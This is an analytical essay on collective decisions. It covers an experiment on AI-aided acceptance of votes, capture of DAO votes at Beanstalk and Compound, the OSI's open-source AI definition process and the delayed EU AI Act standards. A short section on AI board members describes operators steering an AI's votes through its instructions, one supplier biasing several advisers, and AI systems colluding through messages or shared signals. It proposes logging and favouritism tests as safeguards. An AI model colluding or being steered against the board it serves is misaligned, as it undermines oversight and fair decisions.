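Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (April 2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested whether AI could increase it. They recruited 181 people online to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. They told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote, however they had voted.

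The researchers varied two things. About half of the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart of other people, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants could click on a person to read about their experiences and hear recordings of their voice, and had to explore the profiles of three people with different views. The rest saw only the result.

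The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decision was smaller and less certain (0.34, 90% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Participants who saw the chart found the others more rational and more worthy of respect, but were no more eager to meet them. Their own opinions of the proposals didn't measurably change.

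The interview made people feel more heard (by 0.51 standard deviations) but had no clear effect on most other measures. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process and so took defeat harder. A hospital that interviews every nurse and then overrules them might get the same reaction.

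In follow-up conversations, participants asked to see who had voted and how, and wanted the result explained. One objected that majority support is not in itself a reason for a decision. A written reply to the minority would meet these requests better than a chart.

The comparison group got very little explanation, so almost any explanation might have done better. Participants also didn't have to live with the decisions, and it is easier to say one would accept a $30 minimum wage than to work the extra night shifts. The researchers had also selected the people shown on the chart so that average support fell on the winning side, matching the announced result. Seeing this selective chart made participants trust the process more, and a management could use the same method to gain consent it had not earned. If the hospital uses such a display, the nurses and the patients should be able to check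 that it includes everyone.

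## Capture and unequal influence

Capture means that one interest controls a decision process at the expense of the other interests the process should serve. It often works through choices made before or after the vote. For example, whoever picks the people shown on a chart like the one Fulay and colleagues used can win consent without gaining any votes.

### Influence outside the vote

Suppose the hospital board can start the AI discharges on every ward, try them on one ward, or change nothing. Management prefers the options in that order. The physicians like the trial best and the full start least. The AI panel prefers no change, but would rather have the full start than the trial, because one ward would produce too few cases to show whether the discharges are safe. The chair puts two options to a vote, and the winner then faces the third. Any two of these blocs together have the 8 votes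 needed.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every ward beats trial | No change beats every ward | No change |
| Trial beats no change | Every ward beats trial | Every ward |
| No change beats every ward | Trial beats no change | Trial |

The option that enters last always wins, so the chair can pick the result by picking the order. The nurses and patients can't prevent this with their three votes.

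Agenda power seems to weaken when more people pay attention. In the DAO votes that Balietti and colleagues studied, the option the proposal's author voted for had an advantage of 58.8 percentage points. This fell to 39.7 points when the researchers left out proposals with very low participation, and it was between 27 and 33 points in the largest financial DAOs. Wording also mattered, but perhaps less than it first appears. Options that expressed approval had an advantage of 27.1 points, but only 7.7 among proposals whose author had voted.

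Members also need time to take part. If the board meets 40 times a year and each meeting takes four hours with preparation, a delegate needs 160 hours, or four working weeks. Management's staff do this as part of their jobs, while the patients' delegate may be giving up paid work. AI proxies could read the papers for members without staff, but whoever supplies the proxies would gain some influence.

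In DAOs, members may have to pay a fee each time they vote. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, holds a free opinion poll before its binding vote, which takes place on the blockchain and carries a fee. Pahari and colleagues found that more people vote in the polls but many more tokens are cast in the binding votes, probably because the fee matters less to large holders.

Few voters can check what a proposal will do. In May 2023 an attacker copied an earlier, successful proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The copy contained an extra function that let the attacker replace its code after the vote. Members approved it, and the attacker withdrew tokens from the system, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of 28 attacks on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

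For almost four months in 2021, a fault in Tally, a popular website for DAO voting, turned votes against a proposal into votes in favour. *SoK* reports no evidence that this changed any result, but voters who noticed the mistake could not correct their votes once they were on the blockchain.

### Turnout and concentration in DAOs

Token voting is the best-measured case of unequal influence. In the 26 DAOs that *SoK* examined in March 2024, holders used an average of only 5% of all tokens in recent votes.

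*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* has newer figures, from September 2025. In 39 of its 48 DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. In the 36 DAOs where holders must register tokens before voting, they had registered only 21% of eligible tokens on average. Exchanges and lending services held many of the unregistered tokens, and they usually can't or don't vote on their customers' behalf.

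Some protections against vote buying have concentrated voting power further. Curve, another currency exchange, gives the most votes to holders who lock up their tokens for four years. Few people want to wait that long, so a service called Convex locks the tokens for them and gives them a tradable substitute. Convex keeps the votes and now has 53% of Curve's voting power. Delegation can also concentrate power, because most DAOs let a holder choose only one delegate. In Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters.

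*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes an analysis of 872 DAOs. Founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide alone in 7.54% of them. The paper also cites evidence that people who manage proposals trade on what they know, earning 9.5% more than the market.

Voting power can be concentrated without capture, since a large holder may want the same things as small ones, and a delegate may faithfully represent thousands of people. But capture takes fewer tokens when turnout is low. If 5% of tokens normally vote, someone who acquires slightly more than that can outvote all of them, unless other holders notice in time to vote against them.

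### Beanstalk and the borrowed majority

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency designed to keep a stable value, lost about $77 million of its users' assets on 17 April 2022, according to its developers' statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The attacker used a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. The borrower needs no collateral because the lender can't lose the money.

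Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that could carry out a proposal after 24 hours if two thirds of the votes supported it, according to the security company Halborn. The attacker submitted a proposal presented as a donation to Ukraine, waited 24 hours, and then borrowed about $1 billion to buy a two-thirds majority, carried out the proposal and repaid the loan. The waiting period gave no protection because the attacker acquired the borrowed votes only at the end of it.

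Counting only the tokens that members held before the proposal appeared would have stopped this attack. A delay after the vote would at least have given the developers time to react. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) examines another remedy, which is to make voting power depend on how long people have held their tokens. If votes depended on a member's average holding over 30 days, for example, a $1 billion loan lasting 12 seconds would count for no more than $4,600 held all month.

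### The disputed vote at Compound

Averaging token holdings over 30 days would have been much less effective at Compound, a lending service, because the winners of a disputed vote there in July 2024 had been buying tokens for four months. A trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys wanted Compound to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product they had designed. This was about a quarter of Compound's treasury, according to Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO*.

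Supporters of a Compound DAO investment in GoldCOMP put it to a vote three times. The first proposal, in May, asked for 92,000 tokens and was losing by more than seven to one before it was cancelled, according to Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance ‘attack’ passes*. The second lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530, as Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records. The third passed by 682,191 to 633,636, The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reported. Only 57 accounts voted, according to ForkLog.

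Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes in favour of the Compound proposal arrived in the last 34 minutes of voting. Until then it had about 119,000 votes, far short of its quorum of 400,000. They traced 681,879 COMP tokens to the attackers, almost exactly the number of votes in favour and less than 7% of all COMP. People on Compound's forum had suspected that the attackers held about 325,000.

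The researchers partly blame apathy, saying that fewer votes opposed each new attempt. But Tally's record shows about 55,000 more votes against the last attempt than against the one before it. Opponents seem to have misjudged how many votes they needed, so the last-minute voting looks more important than apathy.

People still disagree about whether this was an attack. Humpy objected to the word "steal" because the tokens would go into a trust with limited powers. Wintermute, a firm that votes in Compound, replied that only the Golden Boys could withdraw the tokens, so Compound would have to rely on them to return its money. The group had broken no voting rule, which makes the case awkward for anyone who thinks a fair count is enough.

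The two sides reached a truce two days later, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024). Compound cancelled the payment, which it could do because successful proposals take effect only after a delay. In exchange, its growth team offered a product, still subject to a vote, that would pay 30% of each year's new reserves to people who lock up their COMP, including Humpy.

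Several rules might have changed the result:

- **Extending a vote that reaches its quorum late.** Opponents would have had time to find the 48,556 further votes they needed to win, though the group could also have bought more tokens.
- **Allowing only votes against at the end.** The group would have had to reveal its strength earlier.
- **Letting a trusted party cancel proposals.** Compound adopted this afterwards. In February 2026 it voted to keep the power in place until 2030, as Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) records.
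- **Limiting what one proposal can spend.** A limit of 5% of the treasury would have ruled out the third request but allowed the first.

The power to cancel a proposal protects a group only if someone uses it. Pahari and colleagues studied ten attacks in which people acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, each because a trusted party could block the proposal, but at Yuan Finance the veto holder let a malicious proposal through. Seven DAOs in their study, including Uniswap, still have Compound's three weaknesses: votes that anyone can buy and use immediately, no protection against last-minute voting, and nobody who can cancel a proposal.

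Compound also lent 250,000 votes to eight active participants. Average turnout then rose from 508,000 votes to 713,000, according to Goverland. The increase of 205,000 is smaller than the number of votes lent, so it doesn't show that more people took an interest. The higher turnout does make a takeover more expensive, but the loan gives eight participants a large share of the votes.

### Who controls an AI member

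An interested party can capture an AI member without buying votes. The developer shapes the system's judgement through training, the operator writes its instructions, and somebody chooses the documents it reads. The agents that Mansuri and colleagues tested sided with the majority more often when their instructions said that the team valued agreement. If management writes the hospital panel's instructions, adding one line about the cost of occupied beds could influence the system's vote on every motion. An update from the supplier could also influence every vote overnight, perhaps by accident.

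A supplier gains further influence if it also advises the human members. Suppose the same company provides the AI panel and the assistants that management and the physicians consult, and all three systems favour the same answer. If the threshold is 8 votes and every bloc votes at random, the panel is on the winning side 75% of the time. If management and the physicians each follow their assistant on a quarter of motions, independently of each other, this rises to 86%. The panel still has only 4 votes, so no one could detect the change from the board's rules.

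People sometimes change their minds after consulting AI systems, and in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment some switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Venerina and colleagues' results suggest that a secret ballot would not remove this influence. These were brief experiments with volunteers, and no supplier stood to gain from the answers. A physician who uses the same assistant every day might learn its weaknesses or stop checking its answers.

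In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) warn that governments can come to depend on private AI companies for essential functions. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to triage patients faces the same problem. Its board may keep an AI supplier it no longer trusts because it cannot run the wards without one.

A hospital that includes a panel of AI systems in its decisions should publish the panel's instructions, record every change to them, and have someone outside management approve updates. It could also test for favouritism by asking the panel to judge two contracts that are identical except for the bidder's name, with one from the panel's supplier and the other from a competitor.

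AI systems might also collude by exchanging messages or responding to shared signals. Having them vote separately and logging their communications would make this harder but not impossible.

### The definition of open-source AI

Designing a vote can matter as much as voting in it, as a dispute at the Open Source Initiative (OSI) showed. The OSI maintains a widely used definition of open-source software and wanted a similar one for AI. The most disputed question was whether developers must release their training data.

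Four working groups each examined one AI system: Llama 2, Pythia, Bloom or OpenCV. Their members voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. The organisers added up the votes for each component and compared the total with the average. A component was rated "required" if its total was at least twice the average, and "maybe" if its total was between the average and one and a half times the average.

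The Open Source Initiative (OSI) counted 20 votes for training data, which made it a "maybe". Sam Johnston, a critic of the draft, counted 28 and published the figures in *We heard you*, a discussion on the OSI's forum. The counts differed because the organisers had subtracted votes that the component was unnecessary. Only the Llama 2 group, which included two employees of Meta, the model's developer, could cast such votes, so its members could cancel votes cast in the other three groups.

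OSI staff first defended the count but later accepted Johnston's analysis and apologised in *We heard you*. They explained that they had dropped negative votes after the first group because they made voting too complicated.

The correction did not settle whether training data should be required. Johnston's totals give an average of 19.6 votes per component, and by that average training data, with 28 votes, is still a "maybe". Johnston argued that training data would become a clear requirement if the OSI combined it with testing data, and pointed out that the draft already required a category of training and testing code that had received only 25 votes. The answer depended on categories and cut-offs that the organisers had chosen.

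In *We heard you*, one working-group member who had voted to require the training data thought the OSI was entitled to make a political decision, but asked it not to claim that the groups had reached consensus. The organisers replied there that the process "was not supposed to be democratic". They had meant it to include a wide range of interests, and they treated the split over training data as a working hypothesis to test.

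That is a defensible way to write a definition, but the Open Source Initiative had presented the exercise as a vote. Its March 2024 update, *Open Source AI Definition*, announced "the results of the votes" and the groups' recommendations. People who believe they are voting will reasonably expect the count to decide something, so the organisers should have said beforehand what effect it would have.

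The final definition requires developers to give enough information about their data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release the data. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSIs Open Source AI Definition* (2024) reports both a defence and criticism of this rule. The evidence that the organisers controlled the process is stronger than the evidence that Meta did. Meta took part in a working group, which might suggest capture, but it also rejected the definition because Llama doesn't meet it, according to heise online's *AI definition*.

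### Consultation on narrow details

The OSI at least asked its working groups about the central question. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a review of 80 participatory AI projects. The vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide.

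The article adds that communities mostly take part in the early stages, such as design and data collection. After launch, control tends to return to whoever built or commissioned the system. At the hospital, this would mean asking the nurses how the triage AI's alerts should look, but not whether it may discharge patients. A later update could change which patients it discharges, again without anyone asking the nurses.

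Consulting the nurses in this way can leave them worse off than not consulting them, because management can cite their involvement as a reason to go ahead. Sahoo and Chhawacharia propose giving people more power as the risk rises. People would be consulted on minor uses and have binding powers, including vetoes, over dangerous ones. This scheme has not yet been tested.

Shared authority costs money. The article's author is helping to build a voice-based crisis reporting system in Malawi, where community councils are to oversee data, updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants there cost more than typical AI development budgets allow. It is too early to tell whether the councils will keep their authority once the system is running.

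### Remedies and how people get round them

| Remedy | Route it closes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden stakes in a decision | Open pressure from a powerful member |
| Funding for weaker parties | Winning because others lack time or staff | Pressure from whoever provides the funds |
| Caps on weight | Buying control through one account | Splitting a holding among many accounts |
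| Random selection of members | Packing the group with supporters | Controlling what members read |
| Separate control of the agenda | Choosing the options and their order | Persuading members during discussion |
| Independent choice of AI suppliers | Steering the AI members and advisers | Mistakes that different suppliers share |

Disclosure should cover the vote count as well as members' interests. Johnston could find the OSI's error only because the organisers had published the individual votes. They had also published voters' initials, which let readers work out who had voted for what. Random codes instead of initials would have allowed the same check with more privacy.

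Funding should come from the hospital's general budget, at a level fixed in advance, so that management can't cut it after a difficult meeting. The patients' delegate needs paid time and access to an independent statistician more than another vote.

A cap on votes per account would have done little at Compound. The attackers bought tokens through 29 accounts, averaging about 19,400 tokens each, and could have opened more. A cap might even have helped them by limiting opponents who voted openly with large delegated holdings. Caps work better on a hospital board, where everyone knows who the members are.

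Random selection is harder to manipulate if most of the people invited agree to serve. Suppose the hospital draws 12 people from a large staff, and 10% of the staff support the supplier. The chance that supporters get a majority is about 1 in 20,000. If 90% of supporters accept an invitation but only 30% of other staff do, supporters make up a quarter of the pool and their chance rises to about 1 in 70. Paying people to serve and giving them time off would narrow the gap in acceptance rates.

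Someone with no stake in the result should control the agenda. Each bloc could add one option, and the secretary could draw the order of votes by lot. When preferences run in a circle, as in the triage example, no order is neutral, but drawing lots at least prevents the chair from choosing the winner.

Each bloc within the hospital should choose its own AI adviser, and no company that supplies the voting panel should advise the members. This prevents one company from steering everybody, but the systems could still make the same errors, so the board would still need human reviewers and test cases of its own.

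## Slow consensus: the technical standards for the EU AI Act

Decisions usually take longer when more interests have a real say in them. The technical standards for the European Union's AI Act are a well-documented example. The Act sets out in broad terms what makers of high-risk AI systems must do, and leaves the technical detail to a committee of experts that works by consensus. The committee's first deadline was April 2025, but by October 2026 only one of its standards had legal effect.

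### What the standards do

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and its triage AI is classed as high-risk by law. The supplier must then manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but has to work out what that means in practice. A harmonised standard turns these duties into technical specifications. According to the European Commission, a supplier who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. This presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

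The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing them. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

### Who takes part and who votes

Experts join JTC 21 through their national bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, is one of four organisations that receive EU money to represent workers, consumers, small businesses and the environment in standard-setting. The Commission sends non-voting observers.

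A standard normally goes through five stages:

1. A working group writes a draft and deals with its experts' comments.
2. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment, and vote on the draft.
3. The working group goes through the comments and revises the text.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission decides whether to list it.

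Only national standards bodies vote at the end, so ETUC can argue in the working groups but has no formal vote. A union that wants a country to vote no has to persuade that country's standards body. If unions made up a fifth of the experts in every country, they might not win a single national vote.

Even after a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the listing.

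### From April 2025 to August 2028

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared in July 2024. After they missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission issued a new request in June. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025 and notes that the committee missed that too, while *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat, gives August 2026. Most of the standards were late under either deadline.

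The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so in October 2025 the boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC's work took what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the vote at the public enquiry was positive.

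The November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some experts in the working groups "expressed concerns" about these decisions. The committee's chair responded with a plan to carry out the decisions while taking the concerns into account.

Lawmakers eventually postponed the duties with an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*, duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, in areas such as employment and education, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited the late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

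The first standard to take legal effect covers quality management, or how a supplier organises its work to meet the law. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, already listed it as published. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it was the first for the AI Act. DIN (2026) opened the German public enquiry on the draft risk management standard on 11 September. The table compares the main drafts' current position with their position in ETUC's December 2025 issue.

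| Subject | December 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry open until 22 January | Published and listed |
| Risk management | More than 400 requests for reconsideration under review | German enquiry ended on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for January | Now three separate drafts, in development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February | In development |
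| Cybersecurity | Extensive redraft after the Commission's review | In development |
| Data quality | Working draft expected soon, more contributors needed | In development |
| Bias | Working draft expected soon | In development |
| Conformity assessment (how suppliers prove compliance) | Enquiry planned by February | In development |

### Why the standards are late

The Commission requested the standards late, given the date the law had set. It puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, but its first deadline allowed only 23 months. At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029. The quality management standard was fast by comparison, taking at most 38 months from request to publication. The experts also worked without a final law for the first fourteen months.

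The subject was also new, and the committee's secretariat describes the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. The committee couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard on AI management, because the Commission judged that the standard's idea of risk differed too much from the Act's. When Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

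The secretariat reports that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. A committee can have 200 participants and still have very few who understand neural networks, EU law and the drafting of standards. Newcomers also need help from those same few people.

Consensus took time. Discussing each of the 400 requests on risk management for only 15 minutes would take 100 hours of meetings. The secretariat accepts that reaching consensus and including different views is slow, but considers it necessary for good standards.

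The same working group handled the drafts on risk management and quality management, under the same consensus rules and Commission request. It agreed unanimously on the quality management draft on 14 October 2025. It hoped to finish the risk management draft by mid-December, but the German enquiry opened nine months after that. The consensus rules alone can't explain this difference, so the risk management draft was probably harder to write, more disputed, or both.

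Even after unanimous agreement, the quality management draft took another year to go through enquiry, revision, publication and the Commission's review. Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from each cause, and the organisations explaining it have reputations to protect. But a different voting rule would not have supplied more experts or finished the law sooner.

### For and against the shortcut

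There was good reason to hurry, because without standards each supplier has to work out on its own how to comply, which is hardest for small companies without a legal department. A few experienced people can usually repair a confused text faster than a large meeting can. The working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry and could send final comments. The enquiry would stay open to everyone, and national bodies would still vote once. If the committee failed altogether, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", which might leave outside groups with less influence than the shortcut did.

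The main objection is that the October decision can delay the handling of comments. If a draft passes the enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on that version immediately after publication. In the meantime, suppliers can rely on the first version, including any fault that a commenter has already pointed out. They will build their procedures around it and may then oppose changes. The standards bodies' own definition of consensus requires an attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments, and part of that attempt would come after publication.

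The shortcut also changes how a national body should vote. Suppose it likes most of a draft but thinks the test for bias is wrong. Normally it could vote yes at the enquiry and expect a correction before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, a yes vote helps publish the test it objects to, so the body may do better to vote no. If enough bodies reason this way, the draft fails at the enquiry and the shortcut saves no time.

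Choosing drafters from people who are already active favours organisations that can pay someone to attend regularly. This matters less if the working groups can still substantially change the drafts, but they receive them "for information and final comments", which suggests they have a smaller role than the drafters.

A reasonable compromise would be to skip the formal vote only when no national body has raised a serious objection at the enquiry. Other drafts would get a short, fixed period for answering objections and then a vote. Uncontroversial drafts would move just as fast.

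### How many seats industry has

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on the standards. The European Commission disputed this in its reply to the Ombudsman, citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

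This is weak evidence for either side. A questionnaire covers only those who answer it, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant whose client is a technology company. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients for this reason. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. Outsiders therefore can't check industry's share of the seats.

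The number of seats is also a poor measure of influence. If half of the experts came from companies and worked on the standards five days a month, while the rest could spare one day, companies would supply 83% of the working time. The Commission replied that industry should have a central role because it has the expertise and will use the standards. That justifies giving industry a large role, but not keeping its size secret.

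### How trade unions take part

ETUC has no formal vote, but it still influences how the committee works. In January 2023, it and Small Business Standards, the organisation for small firms, started a task group on inclusiveness, which an ETUC representative has chaired since. The group surveyed participants and proposed ways to widen participation. ETUC also runs the newsletter, which has made the committee's progress much easier for outsiders to follow, since the drafts are confidential.

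The newsletter describes practical obstacles, though its tone is mostly neutral and it isn't a statement of ETUC's own views. For example, national consultations differ in length, and some close before the European deadline, so a union that plans around that date could miss its chance to comment in its own country.

Money is another limit. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not just those on AI. ANEC, the consumer organisation, receives €1.37 million and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. According to the Commission, EU grants cover most of these organisations' costs, but they still struggle with the length of the processes and a lack of standard-setting skills. A slow process therefore doesn't necessarily help weaker participants, because it gives them more time to object but also more meetings to pay for.

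### The Ombudsman's request

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In September 2025, she opened an inquiry into the Commission's supervision of the development of the AI standards (*Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, European Ombudsman, 2025). The inquiry covered the Commission rather than CEN and CENELEC because those two are private organisations.

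The Commission argued that draft standards and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that make AI. But a rule could require experts to disclose their employers and clients without excluding anyone. If the public learns who shaped a standard only after it has legal effect, nobody can use that information when commenting on the draft.

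In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. In the decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho found no maladministration, since the Commission had taken real steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to press for more open procedures, and made several suggestions. The Ombudsman's office publicised the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

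The decision clears the Commission of mismanaging its own part, but it doesn't settle whether large companies dominate the committee. That would require membership figures that outsiders don't have.

### A plan to cut six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standard-setting, which it expects to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Under the proposal, described in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the Commission would set clearer deadlines and could turn to other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised work. Companies could use interim results to help show that they comply with the law. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may issue common specifications because a standard isn't ready.

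The proposal, which the Parliament and the Council still have to approve, would strengthen standards bodies' duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and to be open about their work. It would also give the public free access to standards developed under EU law. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the deadlines would be binding, that national bodies would have to make taking part cheaper for small firms, and that businesses would save an estimated €300 million a year.

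SMEUnited, an association of small firms, warns in *New Standardisation Regulation* (EUbusiness, 2026) that the proposal could reduce these firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation, although standards also help them compete.

Even at the proposed speed of four years, counted from May 2023, the AI standards would have been finished in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk duties were originally due to start. Lawmakers also need to choose dates that leave enough time to write the standards after the final law appears. Broader participation will probably conflict with shorter deadlines unless someone pays for training and experienced drafters.

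### What an outside deadline can do

The deadlines affected JTC 21's procedure more clearly than its speed. They led to a smaller drafting group and the option to skip one vote, but most of the standards still missed them. The Commission couldn't make experts agree by the deadlines, and the committee faced few consequences for missing them. Common specifications could have served as a default, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to write any at that stage.

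Postponing the law also gives some companies on the committee an incentive to stall, because they will have to follow the new rules and a later start saves them money. There is no evidence that any of them did, but a good procedure shouldn't reward stalling. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, so slow work on the standards could have delayed those duties. The final amendment sets fixed dates instead, which is safer because a company that delays a standard now risks having to comply without one.

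JTC 21 is only one committee, so its record can't show how long the work would have taken without outside pressure. The deadlines may have sped up the work considerably, even though the committee missed them. It is also unclear whether majority voting would have been faster, because the effect of the consensus rules can't be separated from the effects of the subject and the inexperienced members. A fair comparison would need similar committees with different deadlines or voting rules.

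It is also too early to judge whether the shortcut lowers quality. Once suppliers have used the standards for a few years, researchers could compare the six drafts given to the small group with those the full working groups finished. They could count the faults that had to be corrected in each, and how many of those someone had already pointed out during the enquiry.
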